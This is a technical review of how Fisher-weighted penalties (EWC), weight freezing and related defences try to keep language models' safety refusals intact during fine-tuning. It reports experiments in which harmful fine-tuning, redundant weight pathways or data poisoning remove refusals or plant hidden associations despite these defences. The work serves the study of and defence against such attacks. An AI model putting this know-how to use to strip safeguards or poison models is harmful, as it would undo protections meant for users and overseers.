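LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, A and B, and usually starts with B at zero. While B is zero, the gradient for A is exactly zero, so a developer who measured importance at that point would rate all of A as unimportant. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) adapts EWC to LoRA but still keeps only the diagonal.

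### Another route to the same behaviour

Redundancy allows a network to lose an old behaviour even if the weights that produced it don't change. For example, suppose the log-odds of refusal in the earlier model are now w = a + uv. At the anchor, a = 6 and u = v = 0, so the model refuses 99.75 per cent of the time. If a developer freezes a, later training can still set u to 4 and v to −3, which lowers the log-odds to −6 and nearly eliminates refusals. The EWC penalty is still zero, because a hasn't changed and the Fisher importances of u and v were both zero at the anchor.

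Gradient descent can't leave u = v = 0, because both slopes are zero there. But weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, and gradient descent can start from any small nonzero value.

The early evidence from language models came from attempts to freeze the weights that matter for safety. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight of Llama2-7B-chat by multiplying it by its gradient and averaging the size of the product over examples of refusals. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Like the Fisher information, it is a local estimate based on gradients.

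Some of the weights identified as important for safety were clearly necessary for it. Removing fewer than 3 per cent of the model's weights, chosen as important for safety but not for general ability, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100 per cent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent originally.

They then froze the weights rated most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests.

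| Weights frozen (%) | ASR after 10 examples (%) | After 50 (%) | After 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped with ten examples but made almost no difference with 100. This is compatible with the removal experiment, because refusals can depend on certain weights even if keeping those weights intact isn't enough to preserve refusals.

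Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They didn't trace any such pathway, and correlations between weights could also explain the result. Even with 67 per cent of the weights frozen, roughly two billion could still move, and their combined effect could be large even if each mattered little alone. The test also counted any response without a recognisable refusal as a successful attack.

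Lee and colleagues tested the same idea with whole layers in 2026. They found the layers where restoring the original weights brought refusals back, froze those layers, and trained the rest on harmful examples. To check whether position mattered or only the number of trainable weights, they also froze an equal number of layers at the opposite end of the network. Freezing 18 of 32 layers during full fine-tuning left the refusal rate at most 1 per cent, although freezing did lower the share of responses that a safety judge rated unsafe.

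Freezing weights can work better when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and averaged the success rates of four attack methods. The average was 53.8 per cent with no weights frozen, 34.0 per cent with 10 per cent frozen and 18.4 per cent with 50 per cent frozen.

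They also measured importance in different coordinates. They rotated each weight matrix to line up with the main patterns of activity on safety examples, then froze the most important 10 per cent of the new coordinates. The success rate fell to 14.7 per cent, lower than when they froze half of the original weights. The sum example shows why this can help. If one coordinate is the sum of the 100 weights, it holds all the importance, so freezing it alone protects the old task completely.

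### Is there a separate region for safety?

A suitable rotation would be especially useful if a few directions affected safety and nothing else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then trained the aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20 per cent harmful examples, and projected the resulting weight changes in various ways to test whether this could remove the harmful behaviour but keep the mathematical skill.

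The projections couldn't limit the rise in harmfulness without also limiting the gain in accuracy. For the Qwen model with three billion weights, the full update raised mathematics accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and a harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. A projection that limited the harmfulness score to 1.69 also limited accuracy to 65 per cent, preserving about a third of the gain in accuracy and about two fifths of the rise in harmfulness.

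Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped more with the useful update than with a reversal of the alignment training. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and aren't specific to safety.

This is evidence against the clean partition of weights that freezing methods would need. It is less direct evidence about EWC, since the experiments did not measure the Fisher information, and a direction that matters for both safety and mathematics could still receive a high importance. In that case, the penalty would protect refusals but make mathematics harder to learn.

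### Holding the weights or holding the output

Lu, Sha and colleagues argue in *Safety Anchor* (ICML 2026) that redundancy defeats constraints on a model's internal workings in general. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the share of harmful responses rose from 8 to 73 per cent. Training on 500 harmless film reviews without a penalty moved the weights more than twice as far.

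The paper groups EWC with the methods that this result undermines, but the penalty in the test treated all weights equally. A Fisher-weighted penalty can rise while the plain distance stays constant, so the experiment doesn't show that EWC would have missed the change. It does add to the evidence that distance alone is a weak predictor of behaviour.

They obtained a similar result with a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations. The average change stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while harmful responses rose from 12 to 59 per cent. In another test, they restricted each matrix's update to a randomly chosen subspace, and more than 65 per cent of the model's responses were harmful in all eight trials. The eight updates were nearly orthogonal, mostly because the subspaces were chosen at random. A restricted update also still has one free number for every row of each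 matrix, or about 1.4 million if it covers all the model's linear layers. The result therefore shows that training can remove refusals within many large subspaces, but it doesn't show that almost any single direction would be enough.

Their own defence, safety bottleneck regularisation, constrains the last internal step before the output. A language model scores each possible next token t by multiplying its final hidden state h by a fixed vector for that token:

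$$\text{score}(t)=h^\top w_t$$

If h stays the same for a given prompt, so do the next-token probabilities, however much the earlier weights have changed. The defence therefore penalises changes in h on a few harmful prompts, which the paper calls safety anchors.

When 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks left an average of 70.7 per cent of responses harmful. Lisa, an earlier defence that limits how far the weights drift, reduced this to 52.5 per cent. The new defence, with eight anchor prompts, reduced it to 5.7 per cent and kept average task accuracy as high as ordinary fine-tuning did. On the film-review task, a single anchor prompt reduced the share of harmful responses from 67.8 to about 6 per cent.

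The clearest evidence for redundancy comes from moving this constraint to other layers. With the constraint at layer 2 of 32, 76.8 per cent of responses were still harmful, compared with 55.9 per cent at layer 30 and 5.8 per cent at the final layer. According to the paper, the layers after the constrained one rebuild the harmful response, and two remaining layers seem to be enough. Part of the difference could also arise because the same penalty may restrain a layer less if its activations are smaller.

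The defence is closer to output matching than to EWC because it evaluates the current network on actual prompts throughout training. It requires a provider who controls the loss. Also, the final hidden state at the end of a prompt directly determines only the first token of the response. Lu and colleagues found that unseen harmful prompts had final states close to that of an anchor prompt, which would explain why a few anchors protect against many requests. However, their attacker uses the standard training loss and doesn't choose data to get around the anchors.

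### Does safety move to less influential weights?

Fine-tuning might also change which weights carry the old behaviour. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* proposes that safety behaviours survive fine-tuning but shift to less influential regions of the parameter space. If so, importances measured before fine-tuning would be out of date by the next round, and the weights that now support refusals might be rated unimportant.

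The evidence comes from two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with seven or eight billion weights, fine-tuned on the harmless Dolly data. Across 330 harmful instructions, the losses of the original and fine-tuned models had correlations between 0.85 and 0.995, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of data. The paper also compared the shape of the loss on a grid of small weight changes around a Llama model before and after fine-tuning. By its measure, the shape changed by 1.46 per cent for harmful content and 20.37 per cent for general instructions.

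These measurements support the first half of the proposal better than the second. Even the first half isn't certain, because a shift that affects all examples equally doesn't change a correlation, which could stay near 1 even if every harmful response became more likely. The grid covered only two directions, and neither measurement shows which weights carried the behaviour before or after. The move to less influential regions is therefore an interpretation of the results rather than something the paper observed.

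### What a better Fisher approximation can recover

Defenders of quadratic penalties can reply that the diagonal is only the cheapest version. The most common alternative, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), includes interactions within each layer. For a layer with inputs x, let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight matrix is then exᵀ, and K-FAC approximates the layer's Fisher matrix from two much smaller ones:

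$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes G,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of G. If D is the change in the layer's weight matrix, the penalty is ½ tr(DᵀGDA), which can be computed without building A ⊗ G. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full Fisher block has about 280 trillion entries, while A and G together have 33.6 million, only twice as many as the diagonal.

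*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) applied K-FAC to the Bayesian version of the penalty. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned 50 permuted-digit tasks in sequence. Its final average accuracy was above 90 per cent, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal versions did substantially worse. Recomputing the curvature for earlier tasks at the latest weights made no significant difference, so on these tasks the correlations between weights mattered much more than changes in curvature since the anchor.

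They also trained a network on five image data sets in sequence. Average accuracy was 83.0 per cent with ordinary EWC and 85.3 per cent with the Kronecker-factored version. On the first data set the two were nearly equal, at 97.8 and 97.9 per cent. The largest gains were on the last two, where accuracy rose from 79.8 to 85.8 per cent and from 53.3 to 58.8 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from allowing harmless combinations of weight changes that the diagonal approximation would have penalised, rather than from better protection of the old tasks.

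Kronecker-factored (K-FAC) EWC can also benefit language models. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by McInerney and colleagues with BERT, an early language model, on linking medical terms to database entries. K-FAC EWC reduced forgetting by 51 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for diagonal EWC. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) also uses K-FAC with large language models. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) uses K-FAC matrices for Qwen3-1.7B, estimated from 1,858 of the model's own responses. It describes K-FAC as significantly better than the diagonal approximation, but notes that K-FAC misses dependencies between blocks of weights.

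Wang and colleagues used a simpler structure for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They found that the gradients on different examples pointed in nearly the same direction, so one direction described most of the empirical Fisher. With μ as the average gradient, their penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,(\mu^\top\delta)^2$$

where c is a constant estimated from the gradients. This takes about as much storage as the diagonal but includes interactions across the whole network. It relies on the old training having stopped short of an exact minimum, because μ would be zero there.

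The hardest test divided the thousand classes of ImageNet into 20 tasks. It measured forgetting by the average rise in Fréchet inception distance, a score for how much generated images differ from real ones. Forgetting was 46.2 with replay of generated images alone, 25.8 with replay and a diagonal penalty, and 15.2 with replay and the new penalty. Without replay, the new penalty led to more forgetting (41.3) than the diagonal one (34.2). The test used the same strength for both penalties, although the best strength can differ greatly between versions of the Fisher, so the comparison may be unfair to the diagonal penalty. The new penalty also covers only a single direction, so it doesn't penalize movement orthogonal to it.

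None of these approximations covers all three causes. The table compares their predictions for the earlier examples and for one new case, in which u and v are weights in successive layers. Both weights move from 1 to 1.1, and the correct output is 1.

| Change in the weights | True rise in old loss | Diagonal | K-FAC | Full Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights in one layer each move by 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
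| u and v move from 1 to 1.1 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| u and v move from 0 to 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal reverses through uv while a is frozen | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K-FAC corrects the first case completely. It misses the interaction in the second because the two weights are in different layers. Even the full Fisher predicts no damage in the last two cases, since it contains only first derivatives at the anchor and those are zero for both u and v.

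The full Fisher handles some kinds of redundancy because it measures small changes in the outputs on the old examples, whichever weights cause them. If thousands of weights with low individual importance already influence refusals, the full Fisher correctly penalizes moving them together. It does not protect against a route that is inactive at the anchor, or one that operates only on kinds of request missing from the examples used to compute it.

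## How a hostile training objective interacts with the penalty

If a provider keeps the EWC penalty in the loss while training on data that conflict with the old task, the new data push each weight away from its anchor value and the penalty pulls it back. A simple model of these two forces predicts how far each weight moves, how long that takes, and how much harm an error in its estimated importance does.

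### The balance between push and pull

Let g be the slope of the new loss with respect to one weight, and assume that it stays the same as the weight moves. The penalty adds a slope of λFδ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$\delta(t+1)=\delta(t)-\eta\,\big(g+\lambda F\,\delta(t)\big)$$

The weight comes to rest where the bracket equals zero, at δ = −g/(λF). Starting from the anchor, its displacement after t steps is

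$$\delta(t)=-\frac{g}{\lambda F}\Big[1-(1-\eta\lambda F)^t\Big]$$

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so its pull on each weight depends only on that weight. When ηλF is small, a weight covers about 63 per cent of its total distance in 1/(ηλF) steps. The table uses g = 1, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, and gives distances as absolute values.

| Importance F | 1/(ηλF), in steps | Distance at rest | Distance after 1,000 steps |
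|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |

Without the penalty, each weight would move by 10 in 1,000 steps. The last weight in the table moves almost that far, so the learning rate and the length of the run limit its movement, and EWC has almost no effect. Doubling λ would not visibly change how far this weight moves.

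### The first steps

The penalty doesn't affect the first step, which is −ηg whatever the values of λ and F. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, point out that the penalty in both EWC and SI also has almost no effect just after the first step. They tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. On split and rotated digits, networks trained with EWC or SI lost accuracy on earlier tasks as soon as a new one began, then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap.

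A more accurate approximation of the old loss wouldn't remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the same sharp drop when training includes all the old data. The old loss is also flat at its minimum, so it resists the first step no more than the penalty does.

The earlier two-weight example shows where the recovery comes from. The new task requires the two displacements to add up to 2. Both weights start moving at the same speed, and the important one reaches about 0.14 before the penalty pulls it back to 0.02 and the unimportant one moves further to make up the difference. The important weight can recover because the other can satisfy the new task in its place. If the new objective is to end refusals, no other weight can satisfy it while leaving refusals intact, so there is no reason to expect a recovery.

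### A limit on stiffness

If a weight is so important that ηλF is greater than 2, each step overshoots the resting point by more than the weight's previous distance from it. With F = 300 in the settings above, the error doubles at every step, and after 20 steps the weight is about 3,500 from its anchor. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general learning rate limit for gradient descent with momentum μ as 2(1 + μ) divided by the largest curvature, and its training runs diverged above that limit. A common momentum of 0.9 would therefore raise the limit on ηλF from 2 to 3.8.

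All the weights share the same η and λ, so the stiffest weight restricts how well the penalty can hold the others. Without momentum, keeping the stiffest weight stable means that the least important one moves almost freely for at least

$$\frac{F_{\max}}{2F_{\min}}\ \text{steps}$$

For the range of importances in the table, this is 500,000 steps, and no choice of learning rate or penalty strength reduces it.

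A developer can avoid the instability by applying the pull at the end of each step:

$$\delta(t+1)=\frac{\delta(t)-\eta g}{1+\eta\lambda F}$$

The update still settles at the same point and is stable for any λ, and the penalty now shortens even the first step. The developer can therefore raise λ much further, but a higher λ also makes legitimate learning harder.

### What an underestimated importance costs

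Let H be the true curvature of the old loss for one weight, and suppose that the estimate is too small by a factor of k, so F = H/k. The weight then comes to rest k times as far from the anchor. The old loss grows with the square of that distance, so it rises by

$$\tfrac12H\delta^2=k^2\,\frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2H}$$

With g = λ = H = 1, an accurate estimate (F = 1) lets the weight move by 1, which raises the old loss by 0.5. If F is 0.1, the weight moves by 10 and the old loss rises by 50. The penalty is then only 5, so a developer monitoring it would see a tenth of the actual increase.

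The full factor of 100 takes time to appear because the weights take longer to settle under a weaker penalty, so a short run limits the damage from a low estimate. At η = 0.01, the old loss has risen by 0.20 after 100 steps with the accurate estimate and by 0.45 with the low one. After 1,000 steps, the increases are 0.5 and 20, respectively.

Errors of this size are realistic because confident answers add little to the empirical Fisher. Curvature can also change during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured the empirical Fisher for refusals before and after training on 100 harmless examples. In one part of the final layer, its largest eigenvalue grew by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. If the importance measured before training were too low by a factor of 11.2 throughout, the damage would be about 125 times greater. That estimate is too high, since the curvature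 grew gradually and the empirical Fisher also rises simply because a model has become less sure of its refusals.

Even when the importances are perfect (F = H), a steady push g raises the old loss by g²/(2λ²H), which is larger for weights with less curvature. With λ = 1, a push of 1 moves a weight with a curvature of 0.01 by 100 and raises the old loss by 50, a hundred times as much as for a weight with a curvature of 1. EWC lets weights move in flat directions because small movements there are harmless, but a steady push can move them far enough to do damage.

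Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, find something similar for linear regression over a long sequence of tasks. They start from a penalty equivalent to EWC, which earlier work showed minimises a bound on the error when there is no attacker. Once an attacker adds noise to the labels, a single direction with low curvature can dominate their bound. However, they measure error as the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Prediction error would multiply the error in each direction by its curvature, which would cancel most of this effect. Label noise pushes only weakly on weights that hardly affect the outputs, so the simple model's assumption of a constant push is pessimistic for those weights.

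### Why harmless data often escape

The rise in the old loss at rest is proportional to the square of the slope g. If a harmless task pushes with a slope of 0.01 instead of 1 on a weight that matters for refusals, the rise is 10,000 times smaller. In the earlier example, it would be 0.00005 with the accurate importance and 0.005 with the tenfold underestimate. The push from a harmless task also tends to fade as the model learns the task, and different batches may push the same weight in opposite directions. By contrast, training on an example that answers a harmful request lowers the loss by making refusal less likely, and the push continues until the refusal has gone.

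*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured this conflict directly in a run where a quarter of the data was harmful. The cosine similarity between the new-task and safety-data gradients stayed negative throughout. The sign alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a harmless new task can produce it too. If the new-task gradient g is constant, the weights move by δ = −ηtg, and the gradient of a quadratic old loss becomes −ηtHg. This points at least partly against g whenever g has a component in a curved direction. The measurement does show that the harmful mixture kept pushing against the safety objective.

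A data set's appearance doesn't reliably show how strongly training on it will push a model's weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The gradients of the code examples could align with those of unrelated harmful behaviour strongly enough to give a detection AUC of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance.

Low conflict doesn't guarantee safety either, since the low-conflict examples that Guo and colleagues selected still did a lot of harm. When they ranked conflict a second way, the low-conflict examples did more harm than random ones to the Llama model with the most safety training, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.6 per cent against 63.4 per cent. None of these runs used a penalty, but they suggest that small pushes to many weights can add up to a large change, an effect that the weight-by-weight model leaves out.

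### When the push fades

Real gradients change as the weights move, which puts a ceiling on the k² rule. Suppose the new loss is ½a(δ − m)², so that it is lowest at δ = m. The weight then comes to rest at

$$\delta=\frac{a\,m}{a+\lambda F}$$

and never passes m, however small its importance. Take a = 0.1 and m = 10, which gives a push of 1 at the anchor. With H = λ = 1, an accurate importance lets the old loss rise by 0.41, a tenfold underestimate gives 12.5, and an importance of zero gives 50. The tenfold error therefore multiplies the damage by 30 instead of 100, and no error can multiply it by more than 121.

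The limit on how far the weight moves comes too late to preserve refusals. In the one-weight model, where w is the log-odds of refusal, let training resume at w = 6 with new data that reward only compliance. The gradient on w then has magnitude p, the current probability of refusal, which is almost 1 at the start. With the exact Fisher and λ = 1, the linear model predicts a displacement of about 400. The gradient actually shrinks as the model learns to comply, so the weight moves less than 10 and stops at w = −3.7, where the model refuses only 2.4 per cent of the time.

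The optimiser also affects how fast a weight moves. Adam divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small but steady gradient moves a weight about as fast as a large one. If the penalty is negligible, a steady gradient of 0.001 moves a weight 0.01 in 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and about 10 with Adam at the same rate. The resting point doesn't change, but the weight can reach it much sooner.

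### Raising the penalty strength

In the linear model, a tenfold increase in λ reduces the damage a hundredfold, but it also makes the penalty ten times stiffer on weights that the customer's task legitimately needs to move. The table compares a hostile push of 1 on a weight with H = 1 to a useful task that needs to move a different weight, whose importance is 0.1. The useful task's loss has a curvature of 1 and a minimum some distance away.

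| Penalty strength λ | Damage, accurate importance | Damage, importance 10 times too low | Useful movement achieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 91 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 9 |

Raising λ to 10 fully compensates for the tenfold underestimate, at the cost of nearly half of the useful movement.

Preserving a confident refusal requires a stronger penalty. Holding the one-weight model at w = 2, where it still refuses 88 per cent of the time, takes λ = 89 with the exact Fisher and about 36,000 with the empirical one. At λ = 36,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable for any weight with an importance above 0.0056. Light poisoning is much easier to resist than a wholly hostile data set. If only a tenth of each batch is harmful and the rest doesn't affect w, the harmful gradient is a tenth as large, and so are the required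 values of λ.

Repeated fine-tuning makes the trade-off worse, because importances from successive tasks add up. For a fixed-size network trained with squared error and EWC, *NORACL* (2026) derives that the share of new information the output weights take in falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far. Both attacks and useful training would therefore meet more resistance on the twentieth task than on the second.

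Hu and Duan prove that a better choice of λ can't always remove this difficulty. They consider every penalty of the form ½(θ − θ_previous)ᵀM(θ − θ_previous), where M can be any matrix and can differ between tasks, and an attacker who can poison a fixed fraction of the tasks. If the attacker can shift the data consistently in one direction, then for some problems no choice of M guarantees that the model converges to the right answer. The same is true if the poison is random noise whose size can grow with the number of tasks. A consistent shift looks statistically like a real change in the task, so a penalty strong enough to block it also blocks real changes. This is a worst-case result about endless sequences of tasks, so it doesn't rule out useful protection in a particular fine-tuning run.

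### Early poisoning experiments

The best-known attacks on EWC and SI date from before 2025 and used small image networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Umer and Polikar trained networks on five tasks made from rotated MNIST digits (*Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, 2021). They poisoned 1 per cent of the training data in every task except the first, so that the networks would misread digits carrying a mark invisible to people. They then tested the networks on marked images from the first task.

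| Method | Task 1, no attack (%) | Task 1, marked images after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2 | 9.7 |
| Online EWC | 87.1 | 9.7 |
| SI | 88.3 | 11.1 |

Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed. The test doesn't show that the networks forgot how to read ordinary digits from the first task, although Umer and Polikar describe the result as forced forgetting. A network scores about 10 per cent if it gives every marked image the attacker's chosen label. The original data contained no marked images, so even the exact old loss might have stayed low during the attack. Accuracy also fell from above 95 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent for two methods that replay generated images of old tasks, although the attack on them used poisoned images from the first task itself.

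In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) tested real forgetting. Their attacker knew the current weights and the next task's data, but did not have the old data or know which continual-learning method the victim used. The victim was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a separate output layer for each task. The table gives the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, after training on a final task with clean images, images with random noise, or images with poison of the same maximum size.

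| Data set | Method | Clean | Random noise | Targeted poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | −5.2 | −12.2 | −29.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAS | −1.8 | −9.6 | −17.9 |
| miniImageNet | EWC | −3.9 | −14.6 | −34.4 |
| miniImageNet | MAS | −6.7 | −18.8 | −38.4 |
| tinyImageNet | EWC | −0.4 | −7.3 | −25.9 |
| tinyImageNet | MAS | −1.1 | −8.0 | −28.0 |

Targeted poison did two to four times as much harm as random noise in these tests, which fits the idea that the direction of a push on the weights matters more than its size. The clearest case is a smaller dose on CIFAR-100, where random noise left EWC's forgetting unchanged at 5.1 points, while poison raised it to 12.6. But at the larger dose on CIFAR-100, random noise hurt Riemannian walk, a method related to EWC, slightly more than this poison did.

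The attack also reduced accuracy on the new task. With EWC on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the final task fell from 68.3 to 25.5 per cent, a drop that an attentive developer would notice. A version designed to be less conspicuous left final-task accuracy at 42.2 per cent and still caused 24.7 points of forgetting.

Abbasi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 attack at different penalty strengths. The best setting for clean data was λ = 500,000, and raising it further weakened the attack only slightly while making the network much worse overall. The linear model predicts that damage falls steeply as λ rises, so something else must have limited the benefit. Much of the forgetting may have come through weights with importances so low that they moved freely at every strength tested, but the experiment didn't track which weights moved. In the notation used here, with λ = 500,000 and their learning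 rate of 0.01, updates to any weight with an importance above 0.0004 would be unstable.

### Newer experiments

An attacker doesn't always need access to the model. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) degraded the images of one task with standard corruptions such as blur. They trained a ResNet-32 and tested it without indicating which task each image came from. The results for EWC were mixed. Corrupting every class in the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks didn't hurt accuracy on earlier classes, which was 25.7 per cent just after that task, compared with 22.2 for clean data. Corrupting only half of that task's classes reduced it to 6.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100 in six tasks, final accuracy over all classes fell from 33.9 per cent to between 30.8 and 32.9, depending on the corruption.

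These small losses aren't good evidence that EWC resists poisoning. Its final accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was only 18.2 per cent, so it had little accuracy to lose. Learning without forgetting (LwF), an output-matching method, fell from 60.5 to 46.0 per cent when half of the classes in one task were corrupted.

When Pawlak and colleagues increased the regularisation strength λ from 1 to 10, the harm to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the harm to earlier ones rose from 3.1 to 7.1. Most of their other detailed tests used LwF, so this pattern may not carry over to EWC. They link the result to plasticity, a network's capacity to learn. A less plastic network is harder to poison, and one with frozen weights can't be poisoned at all. That would explain the smaller harm to later tasks, but not the greater harm to earlier ones.

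Hu and Duan used longer sequences of 100 tasks, with a pretrained vision model on CIFAR-100 and a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. When they poisoned ten tasks at random, EWC learned more slowly than on clean data. iCaRL, which trains on stored clean examples as well as new data, did better. But when the poison was noise and occurred frequently, iCaRL did significantly worse than the methods with a penalty. A penalty can therefore help against noise that has no consistent direction, even though it works poorly against a consistent shift.

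The most effective defence tested against occasional poisoning was to detect it. This method compared the latest two weight updates, allowing for the curvature of both tasks, and discarded both when the difference was unusually large. It caught every attack in the tests and kept accuracy on CIFAR-100 close to that of an unattacked model. It would be harder to use when a customer fine-tunes a model only once, because there would be no earlier update for comparison.

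A strong enough penalty can still block hostile learning. *Beyond the False Trade-off* (2026) describes an effort to plant a hidden association in a text-to-image model without spoiling its ordinary pictures. A fixed EWC penalty preserved the ordinary pictures but reduced the association's success rate to zero. When the penalty's strength adapted during training, the model learned the association and still produced good ordinary pictures. In this case, the protection depended on the penalty's strength, which the person running the training could change.

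## Whether Fisher-weighted distance predicts the loss of safety

A developer can also use the Fisher-weighted distance from the anchor, ½δᵀFδ, to forecast how much safety a model has lost after fine-tuning with no penalty. The displacement δ is known by then, so the developer can calculate the distance directly. A reliable forecast would let a provider rank thousands of customers' models by risk before testing any of them.

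Measuring is easier than penalising in one respect. For a known displacement, nobody has to build the matrix F, because

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top\delta)^2\big]$$

where u is the gradient of the model's log-probability at the anchor. Each example takes one gradient and one dot product, so the forecast can include all the interactions between weights that EWC's diagonal leaves out. It still gives little weight to confident refusals and still relies on gradients measured only at the anchor.

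### Thirty tasks on a Llama model

The most favourable evidence comes from Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (ICML 2026). To second order, they equate the damage an update does to alignment with ½δᵀFδ, where F comes from alignment data. The updates that keep the damage below a limit ε then form an ellipsoid around the anchor:

$$\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon=\{\delta:\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\le\varepsilon\}$$

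The ellipsoid extends further in low-importance directions than in sensitive ones. In experiments with LLaMA-3-8B on 30 tasks, predicted and actual degradation agreed with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. The diagonal approximation scored 0.887 against the full Fisher, so it seems to keep most, but not all, of the information.

The abstract doesn't give the size of the updates, the measure of degradation or whether any of the 30 tasks was harmful, all of which affect how to interpret the result. If degradation is the KL divergence from the original model on alignment data, Taylor's theorem guarantees a close match between predicted and measured degradation for small enough updates, regardless of how refusal rates change. A match with measured refusal rates after large updates would be much stronger evidence that Fisher-weighted distance predicts the loss of safety.

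The one-weight model, where w is the log-odds of refusal, shows how little a high R² can guarantee. Suppose ten harmless fine-tuning runs each start from w = 6 and lower it by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A hostile run then lowers it by 12. The table compares the forecast with the true KL divergence for some of these runs.

| Fall in w | Forecast | True divergence | True divergence ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
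| 0.1 | 0.000012 | 0.000013 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.00031 | 0.00037 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 1.43 |
| 12 (hostile) | 0.18 | 5.97 | 34 |

A straight line fitted to the ten harmless runs has an R² of 0.997. Correcting the hostile run's forecast with that line raises it only to 0.25, still too small by a factor of 24. Fitting a new line to all eleven runs gives an R² above 0.999, because the hostile run dominates the fit. But the new line predicts an impossible negative divergence for six of the harmless runs and far too large a divergence for the other four. An R² should therefore be reported with the range of updates used in the fit.

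### An overlap score for seven data sets

Springer and colleagues tested a similar forecast on data that included harmful examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven data sets, both by updating all the weights and with LoRA. For each weight matrix, they compressed the change ΔW to 4,096 numbers with a random projection P and calculated an overlap score:

$$\text{OS}=\big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

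Here vec lists the entries of the matrix as one vector, and F is the compressed Fisher matrix computed from 100 safe responses. Apart from the compression and the missing factor of ½, this is the Fisher-weighted distance for one matrix at a time.

Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings. SamSum consists of dialogue summaries and GSM8K of mathematics problems. "Alpaca, selected" contains 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

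| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
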